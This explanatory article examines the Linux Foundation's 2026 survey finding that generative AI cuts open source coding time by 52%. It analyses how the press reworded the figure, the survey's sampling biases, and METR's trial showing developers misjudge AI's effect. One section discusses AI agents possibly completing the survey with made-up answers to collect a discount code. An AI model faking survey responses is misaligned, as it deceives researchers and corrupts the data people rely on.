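# The Linux Foundation's estimate that generative AI cuts open source coding time by 52%

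## What the Linux Foundation reported in October 2026

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones worldwide. Some open source developers are volunteers, and others are employed by companies that depend on the code.

To change a project, a contributor (anyone who submits code or other work) usually copies its code, edits the copy and sends the edit back as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect line by line. A maintainer, who runs the project and decides what goes into it, then reviews the proposal. The maintainer may ask for more tests, dislike the design or send the whole proposal back, and eventually merges the change into the project or rejects it. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest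 open-source projects* that a person has to read every pull request before that decision. Writing the code is therefore only part of the job, and people also spend hours arguing about what to build, documenting it and answering bug reports.

Generative AI coding tools produce code from a description in ordinary language. Early versions mostly finished the line a developer was typing. By 2026 a developer could hand a whole task to an agent, a program that searches a codebase, writes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, says in *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) that developers also use AI to understand unfamiliar code, draft patches and start new projects. GitHub credits AI with helping newcomers make their first contributions sooner. It also complains of "AI slop", low-quality submissions that can take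 a maintainer more work to fix than to write from scratch.

Reading code has not sped up as much as writing it. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and that some projects now get hundreds at one time. Some projects have started to deliberately slow contributions. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview sponsored by the software company Red Hat, Red Hat's Brian Proffitt described adding "human speed bumps", pull request forms on which contributors state whether AI wrote the patch and, if so, what prompt they used.

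### The report and its backers

On 20 October 2026, the Linux Foundation released *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The Linux Foundation is a nonprofit that hosts Linux and many other open source projects. Its research arm, Linux Foundation Research, produced the report. In *Red Hat Funded a Report*, Rudra (2026) says this group dates from 2021, and the technology outlet TFiR counts more than 100 studies from it in five years.

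Sam Boysel, a data scientist at the Linux Foundation, led the work and wrote the report with Anni Lai of the Generative AI Commons. Red Hat, which sells products and support built on open source software, sponsored it. Futurewei, a technology company, gave additional support, as did OpenSSF and LF AI & Data, which are both part of the Linux Foundation. These four backers seem to have contributed more than money. The Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* introduces the project to respondents as a "collaboration" among all four.

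Proffitt also wrote the report's foreword. His team at Red Hat handles the company's communication about AI and open source, so he is not a neutral reader. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, a blog post by Carter, the Linux Foundation's head of research, shares the report's title and quotes him calling the survey "a measured look" at where things stand. "Measured" describes the survey's tone, since the survey did not time developers' work.

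Red Hat's sponsorship probably shouldn't worry readers much. The company has an interest in AI looking useful, but it also depends on maintainers who are struggling with the results. The Foundation also included an unfavorable finding in the same headline as the 52% estimate, that respondents thought a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop. The wording of the 52% estimate is a bigger problem than the sponsorship.

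### Four wordings of the finding

The survey had 234 respondents, and those who used AI estimated how long their work took with and without it. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети ускорили написание кода на 52%. Но у громкой цифры есть подвох*, gives average estimates of 4 hours 18 minutes without AI and 2 hours 6 minutes with it for writing the code of a typical task, a fall of 51% or 52% depending on how the hours are rounded. The respondents made similar estimates for other activities, six in all according to Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »*. Writing code had the largest average saving, compared with 44% for reviewing changes and giving feedback and 19% for discussing proposals, the smallest.

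Four descriptions of these results are in circulation, and they do not mean the same thing.

The Linux Foundation's press release is headlined "New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time in Half". According to its summary, AI boosts productivity "by up to 50% across all types of OSS development tasks" (OSS is open source software). The report's web page lists "19%–52% time savings using AI across tasks". Rudra gives the most specific version, reporting that respondents estimate that code authoring takes 52% less time on average.

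The data support only the last version, which names the activity and makes clear that the number is an average of respondents' own estimates.

"19%–52%" is also accurate, and it is more informative in one way because it shows that 52% is the top of the range, but it is easy to misread. The range covers average savings for different activities, so it does not mean that every developer saved at least 19%. In fact, 21% of respondents estimated that complex tasks took them longer with AI.

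"In half" is fair rounding if "coding time" means time spent writing code. But a reader could easily take it to mean time spent on open source work in general, and the survey's figures for discussion and review are too low to support that claim. "Cuts" also implies an established effect, when the estimate reflects what 234 people, or some of them, believed about their own work.

"Up to 50% across all types" is the worst of the four. "Up to" suggests a ceiling that only some tasks reach, while "across all types" suggests that they all reach it. The ceiling was 52%, but the two-point difference hardly matters. The switch from time to productivity matters more, because halving the time a task takes doubles productivity rather than raising it by 50%.

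### Time saved, speed and output

Studies of AI coding tools quote their results in three units, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Time reduction is the percentage by which the time for a task falls. If a 100-minute task now takes 48 minutes, the time reduction is 52%. The speedup factor is the old time divided by the new time, here 100/48, or about 2.08. Throughput is the amount of work someone finishes in a fixed period, such as tasks per week. If a developer works the same hours on the same kind of task, throughput is multiplied by the speedup factor, so a factor of 2.08 means about 108% more tasks.

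If *r* is the time reduction written as a fraction, the speedup factor is 1/(1 − *r*). If throughput rises by a fraction *g* and hours stay fixed, the time per task falls by *g*/(1 + *g*). For example, a developer who finishes 26% more tasks a week spends 0.26/1.26, or about 21%, less time on each.

| Result as quoted | New time for a 100-minute task | Speedup factor | Change in throughput, hours fixed |
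|---|---|---|---|
| 52% less time | 48 min | 2.08 | +108% |
| 44% less time | 56 min | 1.79 | +79% |
| 19% less time | 81 min | 1.23 | +23% |
| 52% faster | 66 min | 1.52 | +52% |
| 50% more productive | 67 min | 1.50 | +50% |
| 26% more tasks finished | 79 min | 1.26 | +26% |
| 19% more time | 119 min | 0.84 | −16% |

"52% less time" and "52% faster" describe different effects. A task that used to take 100 minutes would take 48 minutes under the first and about 66 under the second. The difference is negligible for an effect of 5%, but it grows quickly as effects get larger.

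Time and speed are also easy to confuse when reporting slowdowns. The research nonprofit METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open source developers and found that tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Slides from a talk on Stormy's Corner show this as "Actual Speed −19%", but taking 19% longer means working at 84% of the original speed, a 16% drop. A 19% drop in speed would make tasks take 23% longer. The error matters little in the slides, but comparing that −19% with the Linux Foundation's 52% means comparing a change in speed with a change in time.

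The first of two further cautions about the conversions is that they assume fixed hours. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* used data on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that its use raised project-level code contributions by 5.9%. If hours were fixed, that would equal 5.6% less time per contribution. But a project's hours aren't fixed, and its output can also grow because more people contribute, which GitHub thinks AI encourages. The 5.9% therefore doesn't measure how much faster an individual works.

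Averaging can also mislead. If two developers each have a 100-minute task and AI saves one of them 80 minutes and the other 24, their average time reduction is 52%. Their combined time falls from 200 minutes to 96, which is again a factor of 2.08. But their individual speedup factors are 5 and about 1.3, which average roughly 3.2. From the same two answers, one analyst could report that AI halves coding time and another that it makes developers three times as fast, without either making an arithmetic mistake. So 2.08 is best read as the 52% restated as a speedup factor, not as a finding about how much faster the typical respondent became.

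### How the press repeated it

Most outlets picked up the press release within days, and the care they took varied a lot.

Some outlets repeated the headline. The French site Developpez.com ran *L'IA générative réduit de moitié le temps de codage open source*, a direct translation of "cuts open source coding time in half". In Spanish, *El 25% de los PR en el software libre son AI slop* (Maldonado, 2026) reported a 52% time saving "al programar" (when programming), which is close to the survey's category but slightly wider. *AI is helping coders save time* (Hale, 2026) left the number out of its headline, which loses information but avoids getting the unit wrong.

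Others described the reduction in time as an increase in speed or productivity. The title of Antipov's article translates as "Neural networks sped up code writing by 52%. But the loud figure has a catch". A 52% increase in speed would cut the typical task from 4 hours 18 minutes to about 2 hours 50 minutes. His text gives the right figure, 2 hours 6 minutes, and explains the catch more clearly than most: the numbers reflect subjective experience and are not measurements of performance. Goodtech gives three versions on one page: a 50% acceleration of code in the description for search engines, the correct 52% fall in time spent writing code in the summary, and "productivité décuplée" in the summary's label. The French phrase can loosely mean "greatly increased productivity", but it literally means productivity multiplied by ten, which would require a 90% reduction in time.

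The most common mistake in the coverage was to write "50% faster", which understates the claim. It sounds like half the time, but working 50% faster cuts the time by only a third. When the coverage exaggerated, it usually overstated how certain the finding was. Zorz attributes the figure to people who use AI and reports that the savings shrink as the work gets harder, but puts this under the subheading "The time savings are real, up to a point", although the survey cannot establish that the savings are real. Rudra hedged more sensibly, writing that AI "does seem to save developers' time" before giving the 52% as an estimate and mentioning the slower complex tasks in the same sentence.

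## How the 52% was obtained from developers' answers

Antipov reports that the Linux Foundation ran the survey from April to June 2026 and published the results in October. The 52% estimate therefore applies to the AI tools that open source developers were using that spring.

### Who answered

Rudra writes that the Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters and social channels, and through partner channels that included Red Hat's. The sample was therefore not random, and a random one would have been hard to draw because nobody keeps a full list of open source developers. This kind of recruitment mostly reaches people who already follow the Foundation or one of its partners, so someone who maintains a small library at weekends and follows none of them had little chance of taking part.

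In its public invitation, the Linux Foundation said that generative AI "is transforming open source software development" and asked what foundations and projects "should do about it". That wording probably appeals most to people with strong views, such as those who love the tools or are tired of AI-generated pull requests. Developers who find an AI assistant slightly useful and rarely think about it have less reason to respond.

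The Linux Foundation offered the survey in English, simplified Chinese and Japanese, and told respondents it would take 15 to 20 minutes. It invited contributors and maintainers whether or not they used generative AI. Anyone who finished received a discount code for one of the Foundation's online courses or certification exams, valid until the end of October. Such rewards can draw in people who would not otherwise respond, which usually helps a survey, but this one was worth most to people who already wanted a Linux Foundation course. It may therefore have tilted the sample further towards people already connected to the Foundation.

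234 people took part, but not all of them answered every question. Rudra gives 119 answers to the question about project policies on AI and 111 to the one about the share of slop. Neither Rudra nor Antipov says how many people the 52% is based on. The Linux Foundation attributes productivity gains to both contributors and maintainers, so both groups probably answered the time questions. That would allow for more than 119 answers, but people who don't use AI had nothing to compare and presumably skipped these questions.

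### What respondents estimated

Antipov's averages for a typical coding task convert to exactly 4.3 hours without AI and 2.1 hours with it, so the Foundation's analysts probably rounded to one decimal place. The rounded averages give a reduction of 51%, but unrounded averages of 4.34 and 2.08 hours, for example, would give 52%.

The averages are in hours, which also suggests that respondents gave two times, one without AI and one with it, rather than estimating a percentage. Neither Antipov nor Rudra gives the exact question, and several details that could change the result remain unclear.

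The estimate could depend on whether developers typed in a number or ticked a range. Surveys often use ranges because they are quicker to answer, and analysts then replace each range with its midpoint. Suppose the options included "2 to 4 hours" and "4 to 8 hours". A developer whose task fell from 7.5 hours to 4.5 would tick "4 to 8 hours" both times, so a real saving of 40% would count as zero. A developer whose task fell from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes would save 8%, but the midpoints would show a fall from 6 hours to 3, or 50%. Some of these errors cancel out over many respondents. An open-ended top option such as "more than 8 hours" is harder to handle because it has no midpoint, so the analyst has to choose a value for it.

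The average also depends on whether developers could report a slowdown. If they gave separate times for working with and without AI, they could enter a longer time with AI. If the form only accepted savings of zero or more, the average would be too high. For example, if eight developers each save 60% and two each take 20% longer, their average saving is 44%. Recording the two slowdowns as zero raises it to 48%. The Foundation let people report slowdowns on complex tasks, so it probably let them do so here too.

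Respondents may also have differed on what counts as writing code. According to Antipov, 61% of contributors check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before they submit it. Some respondents may have included those checks in the 2.1 hours, while others may have considered them testing or review. Agents make the time harder to report, since a developer can do something else while one runs. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, the developer could reasonably report either figure.

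The 4.3 hours is probably the less reliable of the two averages, because it is an estimate of how long the same task would have taken without AI. A respondent who had used AI on nearly every task for a year would have had to remember or imagine that time, and developers' estimates of their own savings can be far from the measured savings.

### The six activities

The coverage gives average savings for only three of the six activities: 52% for writing code, 44% for review and 19% for discussing proposals. The averages for the other three must fall between 19% and 52%, the range the Linux Foundation gives.

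That is enough to put limits on a simple average of all six. If the three missing figures were all 19%, it would be about 29%, and if they were all 52%, it would be about 45%. So even on respondents' own estimates, the average activity did not take half the time. (This isn't the saving in a developer's whole week, which also depends on how many hours go to each activity.)

The order is plausible because current tools can produce a lot of code from a short request, whereas a discussion about whether a project should adopt a new design takes as long as the people involved need to agree. The clear differences between activities are mildly reassuring, because respondents who were just expressing a general liking for AI might have given similar figures for everything. But most developers could have guessed the same order without having saved any time.

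The 44% for review can be true even though 64% of maintainers on large projects say AI-assisted contributions have lengthened review cycles, as Carter writes in a post for the Linux Foundation. The 44% compares reviewing with AI's help to reviewing without it, and Zorz reports that three in four maintainers use AI to vet submissions, usually to summarize a change or look for logic bugs. The 64% concerns the effect of submissions made with AI's help. A maintainer could get through each submission faster with an AI summary and still find that submissions need more rounds of review than they used to. The groups also differ, since the 64% covers only projects with more than 50 contributors.

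Goodtech's *Dette technique et vide juridique* gives a higher top figure, putting the savings in writing code at 19% to 58% for repetitive or well-documented tasks. The top figure is 52% on the Foundation's own page and in Goodtech's article from a week earlier, which gives 58% as the share of developers who spend some of the saved time on learning.

The 58% seems most likely to be a mix-up. The later article changes the share who use the time to explore unfamiliar frameworks to 71%, which in Rudra's account is the share of maintainers who say AI makes it easier for newcomers to contribute. The 58% could instead be a real result for simple tasks, which might be higher than the average for typical ones. Either way, the average for code authoring is 52%.

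### Harder tasks

The 21% who reported a slowdown were referring to harder work, but the coverage differs on how hard it was. Zorz writes "the most complex tasks", Rudra writes "more complex tasks", and Antipov refers only to complex tasks. If the Foundation asked about several levels of difficulty, Zorz's wording is probably the most accurate.

This 21% is a share of people, while the 52% is a share of time, so neither can be subtracted from the other. The 21% also does not determine the average effect on complex tasks. If the other 79% of respondents saved 30% of their time and the slower group took 10% longer, the average saving would be about 22%. If the slower group instead took twice as long, the average saving would be about 3%. The coverage does not give the size of the slowdowns.

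Goodtech attributes the lost time to debugging subtle logical errors and misleading assumptions about algorithms. This is plausible, because code that looks right but fails in rare cases can take longer to fix than code that fails immediately. But Goodtech does not say whether respondents gave this reason.

The 52% describes the saving on a typical task. The saving on total coding time could be smaller, because the percentage saved falls as tasks get harder, and the hardest tasks tend to be the longest. For example, a developer might have ten routine tasks of one hour each and one complex task of ten hours. If AI cuts the time for the routine tasks by 52% and makes no difference to the complex one, total time falls from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%.

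### From individual answers to one average

There are two common ways to turn before-and-after times into an average saving, and they can give very different results.

An analyst can average the percentage of time each developer saved, but the result can differ from the percentage saved overall. Suppose one developer saves 90% of a 1-hour task and another saves 10% of a 9-hour task. The average is 50%, but each developer saves 54 minutes, so their combined time falls by 18%, from 10 hours to 8.2.

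The alternative is to average the hours first and then calculate the reduction. In this example, the average is 5 hours without AI and 4.1 hours with it, which is again a reduction of 18%.

If a respondent's task takes time *b* without AI and time *a* with it, the saving is *s* = 1 − *a*/*b*. The first method gives every *s* the same weight. The second calculates 1 − (sum of all *a*)/(sum of all *b*), which is the average of *s* weighted by *b*, so a 9-hour task counts nine times as much as a 1-hour task. The methods agree when savings are unrelated to task length. When short tasks have larger percentage savings, the first method gives the higher number.

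In Antipov's figures, average hours fell by about 51%, so the 52% can't just be the result of large percentage savings on tiny tasks, as the 50% in the example is. Either the Foundation calculated it from the average hours, or the two methods happened to give similar results. The first seems more likely, but the available figures fit both.

Calculating from average hours has a weakness too, because a few people with very long tasks can dominate the result. In an extreme example with ten developers, nine each have a 2-hour task that takes 1.8 hours with AI, a saving of 10%. The tenth has a 25-hour task that takes 4.8 hours with AI, a saving of about 81%. The average time is 43/10, or 4.3 hours, without AI and 21/10, or 2.1 hours, with it. These averages match the survey's, even though nine of the ten developers saved only 10%.

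The real answers were surely less lopsided than that. The median saving would show how lopsided they were, but neither Antipov nor Rudra gives it. Anyone with the individual answers could calculate it. When the survey was open, the Foundation promised to post the dataset on the data-sharing site Data.World. The "Open Data" link on the report's page leads to Linux Foundation Research's general collection on Zenodo, a research repository, rather than to a specific dataset.

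### Chance and self-selection

With only 234 respondents, it is natural to worry that the sample was too small. This turns out to be a fairly minor problem.

Even a random sample would differ a little from the whole population by chance. Statisticians call this difference sampling error and usually express it as a 95% confidence interval, a range of true values compatible with the result given chance variation. For a simple average, the interval extends about 1.96 × *s*/√*n* on either side, where *n* is the number of answers and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around the average.

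The coverage does not give the spread of the answers, but 30 percentage points is a reasonable guess for savings that range from large to negative. The interval would then be 52% plus or minus about 4 points if all 234 people answered, and about 6 points if 111 did. It could be wider if the Foundation calculated the figure from average hours, since the length of tasks varies widely from person to person. Still, if the true saving were small, the survey would be unlikely to produce 52% by chance alone.

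A larger sample would shrink that error. With 23,400 answers, the interval would be less than half a percentage point either way. But more answers would not reduce self-selection bias, which arises when the people who respond differ from those who don't.

Suppose half of all open source developers save 60% of their coding time with AI and the other half save 20%, so the true average is 40%. If the first group is four times as likely to take the survey, four out of five respondents will come from it, and the average answer will be 52%. Surveying 23,400 developers instead of 234 would not correct this error, but it would make the confidence interval around the wrong average much narrower.

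Pollsters try to correct for uneven response rates by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This requires knowing each group's share of the whole population, and nobody has reliable figures for open source developers. Even with such figures, weighting by age or country would not help much if the enthusiasts in every group were the ones who answered.

It is harder to tell whether self-selection raised or lowered the 52%. The survey clearly also reached people who were not enthusiastic about AI. Rudra reports that 53% of maintainers said AI had not improved trust in their community, while 13% said it had. Maintainers irritated by AI may have been especially keen to respond, and some of them may have given low estimates of the time saved.

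A second kind of selection more clearly pushes the figure up. The time estimates come from people who use AI, and people tend to keep using a tool that helps them. If 60 of 100 developers who try an AI assistant save 52% of their coding time and keep using it, while the other 40 save nothing and stop, a survey of current users will find an average saving of 52%. The average among all 100 is about 31%. The Foundation welcomed non-users to the survey, but it is unclear whether it asked any of them if they had tried AI and stopped. Because of this selection, 52% is more likely to be too high than too low for open source developers in general, even if every respondent judged their own time perfectly.

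### Answers from AI agents

Some of the respondents may have been AI agents. In its introduction to a 2026 interview with Carter, TFiR lists the problems discussed, including AI agents gaming research studies and the breakdown of survey integrity. An agent that can operate a web browser can fill in a questionnaire with answers plausible enough to go unnoticed.

This survey was somewhat vulnerable to automated and duplicate answers. The Foundation promoted it publicly and rewarded completion with a discount code. The code appeared only at the end, so an agent sent to collect it would have had to complete the form and might have made up time estimates. The Foundation also chose not to ask for information that could identify respondents or their employers. This protects people who want to criticize their own project, but it removes a simple way to check that each form came from a different,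 real developer. Neither Rudra nor Antipov mentions any screening for such answers, so it is unclear what safeguards the Foundation used.

How far fake answers could skew the 52% depends on how the answers were averaged. If the 52% is an average of individual percentages between 0 and 100, and one answer in ten was fake, the average among real respondents must be between 47% and 58%. If three in ten were fake, it must be between 31% and 74%.

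An average calculated from hours is easier to distort. Among 234 answers, a single invented task of 200 hours without AI and 10 hours with it would raise a true saving from 40% to 51%. Analysts normally remove such entries, and the Foundation's may well have done so. A made-up answer of four hours without AI and two hours with it would be much harder to spot, but it would barely change the result.

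## How developers' estimates compare with measured time

A developer who says that AI cuts a typical coding task from 4.3 hours to 2.1 has to estimate from memory how long recent tasks took with AI, imagine how long they would have taken without it, and settle on a typical figure for each. The estimated saving is the difference between these two figures, and either can be wrong.

### Where estimates go wrong

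People remember striking episodes best. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what developers say AI lets them do, one participant describes drafting a 90-page document in 20 minutes and finishing it, review included, in two days instead of two weeks. Finishing in two working days instead of ten saves 80% of the time. But people retell the 20-minute draft, which would be a 99% saving if drafting alone used to take a week.

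A few wins like that can dominate a developer's estimate of the average. Suppose AI saves a developer 90% of the time on one task in ten and 10% on the other nine, all of equal length. The true average is 18%, but if the developer gives the big win half the weight, the estimate is 50%. An afternoon lost to an agent's mistakes can skew the estimate just as much in the other direction.

Prompting and checking are easy to leave out of estimates because they come in small pieces and don't feel like writing code. A developer who gets code in two minutes and then spends an hour reading and repairing it may remember only the two minutes. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, cite research by Mozannar and colleagues in which developers spent 22.4% of their time verifying AI suggestions.

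Some of the checking also falls to other people. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) distinguishes two views of time saved. The "stopwatch view" compares one task with and without the tool, while the "ledger view" compares two whole workflows, each followed until someone uses the result. In the paper's model, someone who trusts the AI *m* times as much as they should appears to save time on the stopwatch view but loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes on the ledger view, where κ is the average number of minutes needed to find an existing defect. If κ is 30, the loss is about 9 minutes for someone who trusts the AI twice as much as they should, and about 27 minutes for three times as much. In open source, a maintainer often finds the defect, so the contributor could report a saving in good faith without ever learning about the lost time.

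People can also mistake easier work for faster work. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports a study of 1,237 people given simple cognitive tasks. They predicted that they would finish significantly faster with AI, but actual times with and without it did not differ, although people reported less effort with AI. They were not similarly optimistic when they imagined help from another person.

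*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports the same bias. Participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, about 56% of the time for unaided work, but it saved 7.5 seconds, or about 8%. People who had just used AI for a task believed more strongly in its speed, so trying the tool did not correct the bias. These were predictions about tasks of a minute or two, so they only loosely resemble a developer's memory of an afternoon's coding. Still, participants predicted their unaided times fairly well and misjudged their times with AI. This is a reason to doubt the survey's 2.1 hours as well as its 4.3.

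Burelli and colleagues also cite a similar result for programming. In an experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues, GitHub Copilot did not improve completion time or success rate, yet 79% of participants preferred having it. That preference is reasonable, because less tiring work is worth something, but developers are mistaken if they report it as hours saved.

Developers also take on some tasks only because AI makes them quick. In a survey discussed below, METR (2026) gives the example of someone who spends 10% of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and who saves no time on the other 90%. For a 40-hour week, the same work without AI would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so AI has apparently made this person 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, they would have skipped the website and spent those four hours on their ordinary work.

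The problem grows if an estimate covers only tasks done with AI. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cut the time needed for the tasks where they used it by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 13. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain. The Linux Foundation's respondents gave estimates for a typical task, which reduces the problem a little, but by spring 2026 a heavy user's typical task may have been one that AI made worth attempting.

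Most of these errors inflate the saving, but developers sometimes underestimate it. In a 2023 trial of Copilot by Peng and colleagues, developers with the tool wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. On average, they estimated that it had raised their productivity by about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A 35% gain in productivity corresponds to only 26% less time, so they underestimated the time saved by about 30 percentage points. A developer who has lost practice at coding by hand could also underestimate the saving, by assuming they can still code unaided as fast as they did two years ago.

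### METR's trial with open source developers

The closest check on the Linux Foundation respondents' estimates is METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial's 16 developers worked regularly on large, established projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it.

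Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, in tasks of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to have AI either allowed or forbidden, using a simulated coin flip for all but 25 early tasks. Defining the tasks in advance matters because AI can inflate counts of finished work by making code longer or splitting one change into several.

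When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to rush. The developers recorded their screens and logged their active time on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for but not time spent waiting for a review.

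The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A simple comparison of average times showed that tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed, but those tasks had happened to be slightly harder. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is everything else that affects the time. The forecast stands in for difficulty. The effect of allowing AI is then e^β − 1, which came to +19%.

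| Estimate or measurement | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

METR (2026) notes in a later update that the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from +2% to +39%. The lower end is close to zero, and one of the alternative methods that Becker and colleagues tried gave a somewhat wider interval, so the trial is not overwhelming evidence that AI slowed these developers down. It is much better evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because their estimate of −20% would be off by 22 percentage points even if the true figure were +2%.

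For that estimate, developers reported in the exit survey how much AI had changed the time their tasks took. They entered 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow and 1 if it had made no difference. They had done the work themselves and logged every task, so they had much more information than someone filling in a public questionnaire. They revised their view by only four percentage points after using the tools for weeks.

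The "measured" times are also self-reports, but Becker and colleagues checked them against the screen recordings. For the same subset of tasks, the slowdown was 24% by the logged times and 25% by the length of the recordings. Developers could report the time on a task reasonably well when they had just finished it, but they were inaccurate when they compared a set of tasks with work they had never done.

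Forecast times had correlations of about 0.6 with actual times (where 1 would be perfect), so the developers could tell long tasks from short ones. They also had some sense of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less optimistic. This suggests that respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey may have been right that AI helps more with writing code than with discussion, and more with simple tasks than with complex ones, even if all their percentages were too high.

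### Why the tasks took longer

Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of video in detail and analyzed the 84 hours left after removing faulty or unreliable recordings. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Their screens were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%.

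Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand. Such a developer could still feel faster, because they spent less time on the part of the job they think of as coding.

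Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. Finally, the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

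The evidence on ten of the other explanations was mixed or missing. One explanation was that developers knowingly traded speed for ease. Some said that working with AI took less effort, one said there was no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. Another explanation was that using AI led developers to do more than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when AI was allowed, though this difference could be due to chance. The developers who said they did this extra work were slowed down less than the rest.

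The remaining six explanations look unlikely. For example, an unfamiliar editor can't account for the result, because developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still took 24% longer with AI. Developers rarely used AI when it wasn't allowed; the researchers saw three uses in 54 labeled recordings of those tasks. Developers who finished every task they had committed to were 21% slower with AI. The researchers describe this whole analysis as speculative because the study was too small to test so many explanations separately.

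The researchers do not conclude from the main result that AI fails to speed up most developers, that nobody in the trial was faster with it, or that later tools would have the same effect. They also leave open whether better use of the existing tools could have produced a speedup.

### Objections to the trial

lmorchard, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, objected to the "small sample, specific scenario" and wrote that the result contradicted a month of intensive AI-assisted coding. The month of coding is weak evidence, because the trial's developers had the same impression. The sample is a better objection. Every developer worked under both conditions, so a few slow people could not have produced the slowdown on their own, and about three quarters of them took longer with AI. But 16 people can't represent all open source developers, however many tasks they complete.

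Another common complaint about METR's study is that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and METR gave everyone basic training. The slowdown was similar for developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI didn't change it much.

Only two developers in the study had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, too few to show whether long practice helps. One was about 25% faster with AI. The other was slower with AI, and told the researchers after publication that they had misreported their experience and had more than 100 hours. Including this second developer brings the estimated effect of AI for the experienced group to roughly zero.

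The strongest objection to using the 19% now is the age of the models. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. METR itself thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, though selection problems in its follow-up experiment made the size of the gain hard to measure. Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using state-of-the-art tools when many studies relied on older ones, which was fair in July 2025.

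Developers do not necessarily get better at estimating as models improve. If they ignore checking time or mistake ease for speed, the error can persist even as the actual time saved grows. The error could also shrink, because it is easier to tell that an agent helped when it finishes a day's work in an hour. METR said in its 2026 survey report that it knew of no other field experiment that had collected estimates and measurements from the same people on the same scale, so nobody has good data on how the gap has changed.

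Finally, the developers knew their code unusually well. Domenic, for instance, worked on jsdom in the trial, a 15-year-old attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. It has about a million lines of code, and one of its main developers would seldom need AI to explain it. Becker and colleagues agree that this familiarity matters. They found a larger slowdown on tasks where developers had more experience, and one developer new to a Git feature said the work would have taken three more hours without AI. The trial's results therefore apply more to the survey's long-serving maintainers than to its newer contributors.

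Anthropic (2025), which makes Claude, noted in a study of its own staff that the conditions METR linked to the slowdown closely matched the work employees said they kept for themselves. The employees' reported gains might therefore reflect skill in choosing what to delegate to AI. This is plausible, but METR's developers were also free to choose, and they used AI in most of the tasks where it was allowed, including many where it apparently slowed them down.

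### Why the gap cannot be subtracted from the 52%

Developers in METR's study estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but measured time rose by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. This gap probably should not be subtracted from the Linux Foundation's 52% to produce a corrected saving of 13%.

The choice of calculation is also arbitrary. The measured time was 119/80, or about 1.49 times, what the developers' estimate implied. Multiplying the survey's 48 minutes by 1.49 gives 71 minutes for a task that used to take 100, a saving of 29%. Neither study gives a reason to prefer the 13% to the 29%.

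The size of the gap is also uncertain. Given the confidence interval for the measured effect, it could be anywhere from 22 to 59 points, and that range doesn't include uncertainty in the developers' average estimate. Subtracting those figures from the 52% estimate gives anything from a 30% saving to a 7% slowdown.

The size of the error also depends on the situation. In the experiment on simple tasks, people expected a saving 48 percentage points higher than the real one. In the Copilot trial, they underestimated the saving by 30 points, and correcting the Linux Foundation's figure by that amount would raise it from 52% to 82%.

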